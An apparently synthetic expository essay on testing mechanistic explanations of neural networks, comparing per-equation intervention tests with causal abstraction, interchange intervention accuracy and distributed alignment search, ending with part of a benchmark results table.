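# Testing Structural Equations by Intervention in Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

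## Structural equations, interventions and the neural network as a causal model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by describing the computation inside it. A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies them by stored weights and applies a simple function at each layer, and outputs numbers. Training sets the weights but doesn't specify what the intermediate numbers represent. Researchers try to explain what they represent, usually by claiming that the network gets from input to output in certain steps.

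Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a very small example, a network that correctly adds three numbers. Suppose someone claims that the network first adds a particular pair, stores the result (call it S1), and then adds the third number. Correct answers can't show whether this is true, because the network would give the same answers if it started with a different pair or added all three numbers at once. We still need to say what would make the claim true and how to test it.

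One approach treats an explanation of a network as a claim about causes. Suppose the explanation is that a network sums three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third. On the input [1, 3, 5], it should compute 4 before it outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it should compute 9 before it outputs 15. If we replace the 4 in the first run with the intermediate 9 from the second, the output should change to 14, because 9 + 5 = 14. We would have no reason to expect 14 from a network that adds in some other way. Researchers use terms from the theory of causal models to state what such an experiment proves.

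### Variables, parents and equations

A structural causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one structural equation per variable, which gives its value as a function of the values of others. For the adder, with inputs A, B and C and total T, the claim comes to two equations:

S1 = A + B

T = S1 + C

The variables on the right-hand side are the parents of the variable on the left. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) counts Y as a parent of X if there is some way of holding all the other variables fixed such that changing Y changes X. By that criterion, A is not a parent of T. Changing A normally changes the total, but only through S1, so A makes no difference when S1 is held fixed. This is all the claim about steps means. The rival equation T = A + B + C gives T different parents but yields the same totals.

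Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph. The graph is usually assumed to be acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its start. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a formal treatment of the theory, allows cycles and gives an example of the problems they can cause. Let X be 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is at most 5, no pair of values satisfies both equations. If Y is instead true exactly when X is above 5, there are two solutions. An acyclic model has exactly one solution for each input, which can be found by computing the variables in the order of the arrows.

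### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its own equation no longer determines it. A hard intervention replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. The usual notation for fixing S1 at 9 is do(S1 = 9). In the adder model on [1, 3, 5], this intervention replaces the first equation and removes the arrows from A and B into S1. The second equation still holds, so T = 9 + 5 = 14.

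A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a different one. For example, replacing S1 = A + B with S1 = A − B would leave S1 dependent on both inputs, and the total on [1, 3, 5] would be 3. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new function returns the same value whatever its inputs.

All this assumes that one equation can change while the others stay the same, a property called modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates it with a garden hose. Turning on the hose makes the ground wet but doesn't change how rain wets it. Without modularity, we couldn't use the equations of the undisturbed system to predict what happens after an intervention.

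A structural equation therefore describes more than a pattern in the data. It also predicts what happens when a variable is set from outside. Suppose an input X determines a variable Y through the structural equation Y = 2X. Every observation also satisfies X = Y/2, so passive data cannot distinguish the two equations, however much we collect. But if X is 3 and we set Y to 10 from outside, X remains 3. The equation X = Y/2 predicts 5, so it is false as a structural equation for X, even though it is a valid algebraic rearrangement of Y = 2X.

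That equation reversed cause and effect, but an equation can also fail because a third variable affects both sides, as in a loan example that Beckers adapts. A bank grants a loan when the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal three tenths of income plus an initial deposit, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. In the bank's records, everyone with a box has a loan. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and no initial deposit has savings of 9,000 and a score of 75,000, so the bank turns them down. Renting a box would not change that. Raising their savings to 45,001 would get them the loan at any income, because savings are a parent of the loan and the box is not.

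The same problem arises in interpretability. An activation inside the adder might equal A + B on every input tested without affecting the total.

### The network is already a causal model

A trained network fits the definition with no forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small three-layer network as

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are the hidden activations (the lists of numbers that the inner layers compute) and Y is the output. These are structural equations. X is the only parent of H1, H1 of H2, and H2 of Y, so the graph is a chain. The weights fix the functions. In a typical layer, f1 multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Nothing prevents a finer description in which each single unit is a variable of its own.

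Such a model is deterministic, so the same input under the same intervention always gives the same activations. Interpretability researchers routinely carry out these interventions. Setting a unit of H2 to zero is a hard intervention. Replacing what a group of units computes with an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) is a soft one. Patching, which copies an activation from a run on another input, is a hard intervention whose constant comes from that other run.

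A neural network's equations are stored in a file, whereas an economist has to infer the equations of an economy and can rarely set a variable at will. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, brains or economies. Modularity also holds automatically at this level, because overwriting an activation does not change the weights.

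So the low-level equations need no testing, but they explain very little. Someone who can see every weight of the adder may still not know whether S1 = A + B describes anything inside it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the same point about brains in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask how much work would remain in understanding thought if we could record and alter neural activity without limit. On the view they take up, a good deal would remain, because useful explanations of cognition are usually at a higher level that leaves out many physical details.

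### From activations to high-level variables

The low-level model is the network itself, with inputs, activations and outputs as its variables. The high-level model is the small causal model that someone offers as an explanation. An alignment map connects the two by computing the values of the high-level variables from the network's activations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. The high-level model is a circuit with four binary inputs. Its variable B1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 is defined the same way for the other two inputs, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

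The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, two units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and the other two compute the same functions of x3 and x4. The first pair sums to d1 and the second pair to d2. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit adds the first two of these values, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and applies ReLU.

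The first two hidden units together encode B1, which no single unit holds. They are at (0, 0) if the first two inputs are equal, at (1, 0) if the inputs are 1 and 0, and at (0, 1) if the inputs are 0 and 1. The alignment map gives B1 the value 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. It gives C the value 1 if the network's output is 0 or less. The map doesn't use the second hidden layer, which corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

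The network's outputs are correct. If just one of the two pairs differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so C = 0. If both pairs differ, the sum before the final ReLU is −1.98, so the output is 0 and C = 1. If neither differs, the sum and the output are both 0, so C = 1.

B1 = 0 thus has two realisations, meaning two activation settings that give the high-level variable the same value. This is normal, and it is what makes the high-level model simpler than the network. B1 records whether two inputs differ but not which is larger. This omission does no harm here because the second hidden layer depends on the first pair of units only through d1, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

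Other maps could merge activation settings that lead to different outputs. Suppose a map used only the first unit to determine B1, with 0 meaning that the inputs are equal. Then (0, 0) and (0, 1) would realise the same value of B1. But if the second pair of inputs is equal, the network outputs 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, which correspond to different values of C. The opposite fault occurs when two different inputs produce the same activation setting, which would then have to represent two high-level values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that the alignment fails in that case.

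A high-level variable need not correspond to whole units either. In another example from *Causal Abstraction*, two hidden units carry two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) gives them values of roughly (0.94, −0.34) and the input (1, 1) roughly (1.28, 0.60), so neither unit equals either input. Rotating the pair back recovers both inputs exactly. A unit-by-unit search therefore misses both variables, but an alignment map that includes the rotation finds them. A rotation is simple, but it raises the question of how much an alignment map may compute before the computation should be attributed to the map instead of the network.

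Having several realisations also complicates interventions. Setting B1 to 0 is one operation in the circuit, but in the network it could mean writing in (1, 0) or (0, 1), and somebody has to choose. Asiaee therefore lists two maps, one from network states to high-level states and one from high-level interventions to network interventions, and counts the second as part of the explanation under evaluation. A further problem is that the comparison rule would map settings such as (1, 1) to B1 = 1, although no binary input produces them. Should an experiment with (1, 1) count against the circuit?

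An intervention is admissible if the test lets it count for or against an equation, and the choice of which interventions to admit matters a great deal. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) finds that if a model's own notion of intervention determines which interventions are admissible, every causal model of the kind it studies passes as long as it fits the observed distribution.

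### Three positions

The first position is that a high-level equation is true of a network only if the variable on its left takes the specified value under every admissible intervention on that variable's parents (the equation test). *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a criterion close to this, *dynamic causal consistency*, which requires that interventions on the explanation correctly predict the network's next internal states. The second position is causal abstraction, which, in the plain version that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives, takes the high-level model as a whole and requires that interventions on it have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. The third position is that neither test suffices without a further assumption about how the network encodes its variables. This position addresses the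 question in the subtitle of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), whether causal abstraction is enough for mechanistic interpretability.

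## The case for testing each equation by intervening on its parents

Suppose an explanation of a network contains the equation Z = f(PA), where PA stands for all the parents of Z taken together. The equation test counts this as true of the network if one condition holds:

For every input, every combination of values pa, and every admissible intervention that sets PA to pa, the alignment map gives Z the value f(pa).

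To test an equation, the experimenter overwrites the network activations that encode the parents, lets the network compute everything downstream, and then applies the alignment map to get Z. The experimenter doesn't set Z directly, since that would override the step being tested. One combination pa can correspond to many interventions, because a high-level value can have several realisations, and the equation has to hold under all the admissible ones. When the parents are inputs to the network, intervening on them means running the network on a different input.

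To test S1 = A + B in the network that adds three numbers, we run the network on different values of A and B and check that the map gives S1 their sum. To test T = S1 + C, we have to overwrite S1, as in the earlier example with the input [1, 3, 5]. Suppose the network keeps a copy of A + B in its first layer but computes the total by adding the three inputs directly. Then S1 = A + B passes, but T = S1 + C fails, because the output for [1, 3, 5] stays at 9 whatever we write into S1.

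Each test evaluates an equation together with the map from activations to variables. Suppose an activation holds 2(A + B), a later layer halves it, and the map sets S1 equal to the activation. Then S1 is 8 instead of 4 on [1, 3, 5], and both equations fail even though the network adds in the claimed order. Correcting the map to divide the activation by two makes both equations hold.

### Where the test comes from

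Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, dates structural equations to the economists Frisch and Haavelmo in the 1930s and 1940s. Part of a 1938 memorandum by Frisch later appeared under the title "Autonomy of Economic Relations". The important idea is autonomy, which means that the mechanism an equation describes keeps working when something disrupts the other mechanisms.

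The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his theory of causal models on this idea. For Pearl, a structural equation specifies the value a variable would take for every possible combination of values of its parents and an error term, which stands for whatever the model omits. Each equation represents its own mechanism, so any subset of the equations is itself a valid model of the situation in which interventions have disabled the other mechanisms. A network has no hidden disturbances, but a high-level model of it still omits a great deal. The omitted details appear as differences in inputs and realisations, so the equation test has to cover a range of both.

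The philosopher Hitchcock reads each equation as a set of counterfactuals. Z = f(X, Y) means that if X were x and Y were y, Z would be f(x, y), for every x and y. One of Hitchcock's examples shows why it matters that we can set several parents at once. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while his supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died even if the trainee had not fired. To see the role of the trainee's shot, we have to suppose that neither of them fired, in which case the victim would have lived. That combination never occurs without intervention, because the supervisor fires if the trainee doesn't. A network could likewise have a backup component that takes over when the main one goes silent. Silencing only the main component would leave the output unchanged, and we would wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

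The closest thing to the equation test in this literature is a condition that Gallow states in *A Theory of Structural Determination* (2016) but goes on to reject. The condition applies the counterfactual reading to a single equation. It requires that if any subset of a variable's parents took any values, while the other parents kept their actual ones, the variable would take the value that its function gives. We more or less get the equation test if we suppose that an admissible intervention sets those parents' values, and add an alignment map.

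James Woodward's interventionism, which he set out in full in 2003, is more lenient. Woodward counts a generalisation as causal if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold, under some range of interventions, though not necessarily all. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too heavy. By Woodward's standard, this proportionality is a causal generalisation with a limited range. Anyone who requires a generalisation to hold under every intervention must either call this one false or rule the heavy weights inadmissible.

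The same choice comes up for the adder. If its inputs are single digits, S1 never exceeds 18 in an undisturbed run, and T = S1 + C might hold up to 18 and break down at 1,000. Woodward could say that the equation holds over a range. A defender of the equation test has to get the same result by keeping 1,000 out of the admissible interventions, so the two standards may be closer than they sound. (Woodward also defines an intervention in causal terms, and whether that is circular is best left to the question of admissibility.)

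All of these people were writing about causation in general. None of them is responsible for the equation test, which combines Pearl's "every", Hitchcock's counterfactuals and an alignment map from interpretability.

### What the test is good for

Recorded activations may not be enough to determine an equation, because they may not include every combination of the parents' values. Barbero and Sandu (2019), in *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams*, give an example in which a table represents what we know about a system, and each row is a possible state. The table has five rows and four variables, U, X, Y and Z, where Y depends on X, and Z depends on the other three. Setting X to 1 in every row makes Y equal to 2 in every row. In the row where U is 1, we now need the value of Z when U is 1, X is 1 and Y is 2. That combination occurs nowhere in the original table, so Barbero and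 Sandu have to write a placeholder for Z.

A longer table might fill that cell, but *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) points out that the pattern in the table could still disappear under intervention. In a network we don't need placeholders, because we can set the parents to (1, 1, 2), run the rest of the computation and observe Z.

The test also tells us where an explanation goes wrong. Take an invented explanation with three steps:

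D = A − B

M = |D|

T = M + C

Suppose researchers arrived at the model using only inputs of 0 and 1, where it gets all eight outputs right. On [4, 1, 2], however, the model predicts 5 and the network outputs 11. The output alone doesn't show which equations are wrong, so they test each of the three. With A at 4 and B at 1, the map gives D = 3, as the first equation predicts. Setting D to 3 gives M = 9, but the second equation predicts 3. Setting M to 3, with C at 2, gives T = 5, as the third predicts. The network squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value. The original inputs didn't reveal this because they only produced differences of −1, 0 and 1, whose squares equal their absolute values. The researchers can correct the second equation and keep the other two.

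Setting D to 3 in the middle of a run on zeros and ones would have exposed the mistake before anyone tried a larger input, provided that an intervention may use a value those inputs never produce. This seems to me the strongest practical argument for the test. If we know that each step works for values beyond those we have seen, we can chain the steps to predict what the network will do on an input we haven't tried. A match between outputs on old inputs doesn't justify such a prediction.

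### Exact local tests add up

Equations that pass their tests separately may not work together, though chaining the steps assumes that they do. Gallow adapts an example of Pearl's in which a captain can order a rifleman to shoot a deserter. Suppose the captain is actually silent. If the captain gave the order, the rifleman would fire, and if the rifleman fired, the deserter would die. It doesn't follow that the deserter would die if the captain gave the order, because the second conditional is about the rifleman firing while the captain stays silent, and firing on orders might have a different result. The inference also requires that the deserter would die if the captain gave the order and the rifleman fired.

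The same gap could arise when testing a network. Let X be an input and let the high-level model be M = X + 1, Q = 2X and T = M. Suppose the network computes T as M + Q − 2X. As long as Q = 2X, the last two terms cancel, so T = M passes for every input and every value of M that we set. But if we run the network with X = 3 and set Q to 10 instead of 6, the model predicts that T is still 4, while the network gives 8. Intervening only on M, T's sole parent in the model, misses the effect of Q on T that the model leaves out.

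If we close such gaps, passing every local test does guarantee that the whole model is right. Suppose the high-level model is acyclic and its input values agree with the network's. Suppose also that:

1. Each equation gives exactly the right value, for every input, under every admissible intervention that sets the variable's parents, whatever other modelled variables we set at the same time (apart from the variable itself).
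2. Overwriting variables with the activations they already have is always admissible, including on top of other admissible interventions.

Then for every input and every set of admissible interventions, the alignment map gives every variable the value that the high-level model computes.

The proof needs two rules about interventions. Effectiveness is the rule that a variable set to a value has that value. Composition is the rule that setting a variable to the value it already has makes no difference to anything else. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, state composition formally. With w for the interventions already in place,

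if Y_w = y and Z_w = z, then Z_wy = z

where Z_wy is the value of Z when we impose w and also set Y to y. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2014) credits both rules, and their names, to Galles and Pearl. They are not exotic additions. *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) shows that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for acyclic models, so between them they capture everything that holds in general about counterfactuals in such models. In a network composition is obvious, since replacing a stored number with the same number can't change any later calculation.

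We go through the high-level variables in causal order, so that parents come before their children. The inputs match by assumption. For any later variable Z, we suppose that every variable before it matches.

If one of the interventions sets Z to z, then by effectiveness Z is z in the network, and it is z in the model too.

Suppose no intervention sets Z. Its parents come earlier, so they have the same values, pa, in the network and the model. The second premise allows us to overwrite the parents in the network with the activations they already have, and by composition this does not change Z. All of Z's parents are now set from outside, so by the first premise Z equals f(pa). Since the overwriting did not change Z, it was also f(pa) before. The model computes f(pa) too, so Z matches, and we can move on to the next variable until we reach the outputs.

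The case with no interventions at all is included, so the model also predicts the network's ordinary behaviour on every input.

The theorem is false without the second premise. That premise has to be about activations because composition can fail for high-level values. Ibeling and Icard give a minimal example. A low-level variable X can be 0, 1 or 2. X and Y are both actually 1, and setting X to 2 would make Y 0. A coarser description of the system replaces X with X′, which is 1 whenever X is 1 or 2. X′ is already 1, but setting it to 1 by setting X to 2 changes Y from 1 to 0, which violates composition.

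Merging values is often harmless. In the same paper's example, a study of aspirin might record only whether people took it, not whether the dose was 300 or 600 mg. That works as long as each person's outcome would be the same at either dose. It becomes a problem when the doses have different effects and the experimenters only ever try one of them.

The matching circuit discussed earlier can go wrong in this way. Its variable B1 is 0 when the first two inputs differ, and the network can realise B1 = 0 with activations of either (1, 0) or (0, 1) on two units. Suppose we damage the network so that its second layer ignores the second of these units, and the only admissible way of setting B1 to 0 is to write in (1, 0). The equation for C then passes every test, since the damage never shows, and the equation for B1 passes too. But on the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the activations are naturally (0, 1),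 so the damaged network treats the first pair as equal and its output corresponds to C = 1. The circuit gives C = 0, so the model as a whole is wrong even though both equations passed. If overwriting with existing activations had been admissible, the tests would have included (0, 1) and the equation for C would have failed.

The first premise takes the most runs to test. Suppose a variable Z has two binary parents in a model with eight other binary variables, and every value has only one realisation. Setting the parents in every way takes 4 runs per input, and setting the other eight variables as well takes 1,024. Knowing the network's wiring can reduce this number, because a variable whose activations can't reach Z except through Z's parents doesn't need testing. The premise also requires each equation to be exactly right, because small errors can accumulate along the chain.

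### True equations that explain nothing

Offering the network as an explanation of itself easily passes the equation test, because the low-level equations hold automatically, but it explains very little. At the other extreme, the single equation T = A + B + C passes for any network that adds correctly, since T's only parents are the inputs. This equation is easy to understand but gives no information about how the network gets its answer.

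I think a defender of the test should concede this. Passing the test can be at most a condition of truth, and we need another criterion for which true equations are worth having. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, base theirs on compression. On their view, we understand a phenomenon when we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They add that compression isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor it.

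The truth condition is still needed. A short, readable account of steps that the network doesn't take doesn't explain the network, however much understanding it seems to give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, and they call the missing property explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's own. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs. Checking for explanatory faithfulness would therefore expose an explanation that reaches the right total through the wrong steps, if its intermediate values differed from the network's.

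Explanatory faithfulness is still a different standard from the equation test. Its definition compares values on inputs drawn from a distribution, requires only a close match, and doesn't mention intervention. In the earlier example, the adder computes A + B and stores it but never uses it. If we compare only the activations that the explanation mentions, they match exactly on every input. The explanation is therefore faithful by the letter of the definition, yet T = S1 + C fails as soon as someone overwrites S1. This is probably not what Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend, since elsewhere in the paper they describe explanatory faithfulness as agreement in causal structure at each stage of the chain. The equation test is one way to make that stronger description precise.

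### Do counterfactuals say what an equation means?

Gallow's objection is more fundamental than the triviality objection. He argues from modularity that the counterfactual reading gives the wrong meaning for a structural equation.

Gallow distinguishes weak modularity, which requires only that the other variables' equations still fit the values after an intervention, from strong modularity, which requires that they also remain correct as structural equations. He argues that we need strong modularity, since an equation might fit the new values by accident. But counterfactuals about the actual situation don't establish it. In the firing squad example, we can learn from them that the deserter would die if the captain gave the order, but not that the death would then still depend on whether the rifleman fired.

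If we added that as an extra requirement, we would need a similar one for the situation after two interventions, and another for the situation after three. We can reset a variable any number of times, so the list never ends. Gallow concludes that no finite number of counterfactuals is enough, even when the variables have only finitely many values.

Gallow's alternative is that an equation is correct if it holds throughout a suitable region of possibilities. The region must include the actual situation, and supposing different values for the model's other variables, however many times, must never take us outside it. Within the region, the parents' values suffice for their child's value. An intervention on a variable is then a supposition that takes us outside the region for that variable's own equation but keeps us inside the regions for all the others. Gallow also requires that no rival model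 with the same variables and extra dependencies meets the same standard.

For neural networks, I don't think the regress is much of a threat. Barbero and Sandu show that in an acyclic model, setting two separate groups of variables one after the other, in either order, has the same effect as setting both at once. If we set the same variable twice in a run, only the last value counts. A sequence of interventions on a network therefore has the same effect as a single joint intervention. If the test covers every input and every joint setting, and combinations of admissible interventions are themselves admissible, further interventions add no new cases to test and the regress ends. The set of all such runs is the kind of closed region that Gallow wants.

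His objection does count against the test that sets only the parents. In the network that computes M + Q − 2X, the equation T = M held in every run in which we set M alone, but failed once we set Q. We would never find this failure of modularity by testing parents in otherwise undisturbed runs.

Gallow's account would also change what counts as a counterexample, because in a footnote he restricts the domain of each equation to the values that the parents' own equations can produce. For an adder with single-digit inputs, that limits S1 to the range from 0 to 18, so a breakdown at 1,000 wouldn't make T = S1 + C false. But the restriction would also make M = |D| count as correct for the network that squares when its inputs are 0 and 1, since D can then only be −1, 0 or 1. The result of setting D to 3 wouldn't count against the equation, which would become false only when we allowed larger inputs.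 Anyone who wants to use the test to predict errors on inputs they haven't tried therefore has a reason to reject the restriction.

Gallow recognizes that the choice of region can make determination too easy to establish. For example, his height would determine the size of the Earth if we considered only possibilities in which the Earth's diameter is a fixed multiple of his height. To prevent this, he borrows a selection function from the counterfactual theory. The function picks out the possibilities to consider when we suppose that a variable has some value, but he leaves open which selection function is right. In a network, supposing that S1 is 9 means choosing some activations that encode 9. His theory must therefore specify which interventions are admissible, just as the equation test must.

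## The case for testing the whole model by intervening on activations

The equation test checks a high-level model's equations one at a time, whereas causal abstraction tests the whole model together. We intervene on the network, run it, and use the alignment map to read off the high-level values. We also carry out the matching intervention on the high-level model and solve its equations. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two sets of values agree for every variable and every allowed intervention.

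With L for the network and H for the high-level model, the condition is

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under an intervention i, and Solve gives the values of all the variables at the end of the run. The alignment map is τ, and ω(i) is the high-level intervention that corresponds to i. This is called the commuting condition because mathematicians say that two such routes commute.

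Testing the whole model can catch errors that intervening only on a variable's parents misses. The network that computes T as M + Q − 2X passed the equation test for T = M as long as nobody intervened on Q. But Q is a variable in the high-level model, so testing the whole model includes interventions on Q, and these show that the model is wrong.

### Which interventions have to agree

The strictness of the condition depends on which interventions "every" covers, and these have changed from one definition to the next.

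Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) introduced the condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* and called a model that meets it an "exact transformation" of the more detailed one. Their definition covers hard interventions and requires a way of matching low-level interventions to high-level ones so that the two routes give the same result. The matching has to preserve order, so if one intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts. The definition doesn't tie a high-level variable to any particular part of the low-level system.

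In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2019) introduced constructive abstraction, which ties the variables of a high-level model to those of a low-level one. Each high-level variable has its own non-overlapping cluster of low-level variables, whose values determine its value. Only interventions that fix whole clusters then count. Beckers and Halpern also require the map from clusters to high-level variables to assign a value to every setting of a cluster, however odd, so a researcher can't excuse a failed trial by saying that its activations had no meaning.

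Geiger and colleagues, whose *Causal Abstraction* reached its final form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extend the list to include what they call interventionals, which can depend on what a variable would have computed anyway. For example, setting the tens digit of a variable to 7 turns 345 into 375 and 12 into 72. A hard intervention can't do this because it ignores the old value. To keep the larger space manageable, they restrict the list to families of interventionals that behave like hard interventions: the order of changes to different variables doesn't matter, and a second change to the same variable overrides the first. Interventionals let us alter one thing that a group of units encodes and leave the rest unchanged.

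They shorten the list by allowing the alignment map to be partial. Some activations may have no high-level value, and an intervention that sets the model's activations to those values doesn't count.

One of Geiger and colleagues' own examples shows how much the list matters. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units hold ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and it outputs half their sum. On (7, 4) the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify this network by dropping variables, merging variables and merging values, three operations that suffice to build any alignment. They drop the third unit, merge the other two into one variable, and merge that variable's values until it records only whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The resulting model compares the two numbers and copies the larger one to the output.

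They present this as an abstraction of the network, and the two agree on every input. But suppose we run the network on (7, 4) and overwrite the first two units with (5, 0), their values on (9, 4). The network now outputs (5 + 0 + 11)/2 = 8. The simplified model still predicts 7, because the first number is larger in both runs and so the comparison variable hasn't changed. The network adds half the gap between the numbers to half their sum, so it needs the size of the gap, which the simplified model omits. By the commuting condition, the simplified model is false unless we remove interventions on the comparison variable from the list.

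### From one swap to a score

The value that replaced the pair of units came from another run of the same network. Replacing activations this way is called an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, replace some of the base run's activations with those from the source run, and let the base run finish. Then we make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the two models' outputs.

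For the adder, the hypothesis is S1 = A + B and T = S1 + C. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 6), so S1 is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. If S1 in the base run is set to its source value, the hypothesis implies an output of 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. We then run the network on the base input, replacing the activations we have aligned with S1 with their values from the source run. An output of 12 would count in favour of the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and an output of 15, the source's own total, would suggest that the swap carried over all three numbers.

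This trial can't show which two numbers the activation adds, because each source number is 3 larger than the base number it replaces. Swapping in the sum of any two source numbers therefore raises the total by 6. An activation that held B + C would give 11 + 1 = 12, and one that held A + C would give 10 + 2 = 12. The numbers that Stanford AI Lab chose do distinguish the three hypotheses. With the base [1, 3, 5] and the same source, the total would be 14 if the activation held A + B, 12 if it held B + C, and 13 if it held A + C.

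One trial is never enough to test the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. Using different inputs makes the test harder, and Stanford AI Lab reports networks that have perfect accuracy on the task but not under interchange interventions.

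The score depends heavily on how we draw the inputs. Suppose the activations hold B + C, but the hypothesis is that they hold A + B, and we draw each input independently, with every value equally likely. If the inputs are zeros and ones, the false hypothesis passes 37.5% of the trials by coincidence. If they are digits from 0 to 9, it passes 6.7%. A score of 40% could therefore be weak or strong evidence for a hypothesis, depending on what a wrong hypothesis would have scored on the same trials.

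In a small enough case, we can run every trial. Geiger and colleagues built a network for a version of the earlier matching task in which each input consists of four shapes, each one of three kinds. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. They provide code that checks the high-level model against the network on all of these, and the model passes. Nobody can do this for a language model, so its score always comes from a sample.

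### Distributed alignment search

These tests require us to know which activations correspond to each variable. Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible alignments in a large network astronomical, and its researchers at first narrowed the search with rough methods, such as training a classifier to find which activations carry a given piece of information. Swapping units also fails when no set of units holds the variable by itself.

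In the earlier example, two hidden units carry two binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Here the network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The base input (1, 0) gives the units the values (0.94, −0.34), and the source input (0, 1) gives them (0.34, 0.94). We want to replace only the second input with its value from the source, which should make both inputs 1 and the output 1. Swapping the second unit gives (0.94, 0.94), which matches none of the four possible input pairs, and the network outputs 0. Swapping the first unit doesn't work either. But if we undo the rotation, the two runs become (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can then replace the second coordinate to get (1, 1) and rotate again, which gives (1.28, 0.60) and an output of 1.

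Here we knew the angle. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it:

1. Choose a high-level variable, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation of that layer's activation space.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the activations from both runs.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish the base run.
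5. Work out what the high-level model outputs after the same swap, and adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves towards that answer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed, so its training changes only the coordinates in which we describe the activations. A rotation can always be undone, so it loses no information. Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a network that had learned the matching task from examples. They could not tell from its weights whether it compared the pairs first, but they found a rotation under which the high-level model was an abstraction of the network.

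DAS searches for the alignment that gives the hypothesis its best score, so a good result partly reflects the search. Testing on new pairs helps detect a rotation that has overfit the training pairs, but a very flexible map could make almost any hypothesis fit the new pairs too, which is a reason to restrict the search to rotations.

### What the 2025 benchmark found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares DAS, which Geiger helped invent, with four other ways of locating a variable in a language model. The crudest swaps a layer's whole activation vector at one position in the text. Another learns which individual units to swap. The third learns which principal components to swap, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. The fourth learns which features of a sparse autoencoder to swap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations using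 a few features from a very large set.

The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis was that a model first computes the right answer's position and then retrieves the letter at that position. The trials can distinguish these two variables when the source has its answer in a different position and uses different letters from the base. Swapping the position should then produce the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the answer should produce the source's letter.

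The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Chosen units | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice, position | Gemma-2 | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Simple multiple choice, position | Llama-3.1 | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
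| Simple multiple choice, position | Qwen-2.5 | 76 (96) | 57 (100) | – | 42 (95) |
| School science questions, position | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| School science questions, position | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Facts about cities, continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
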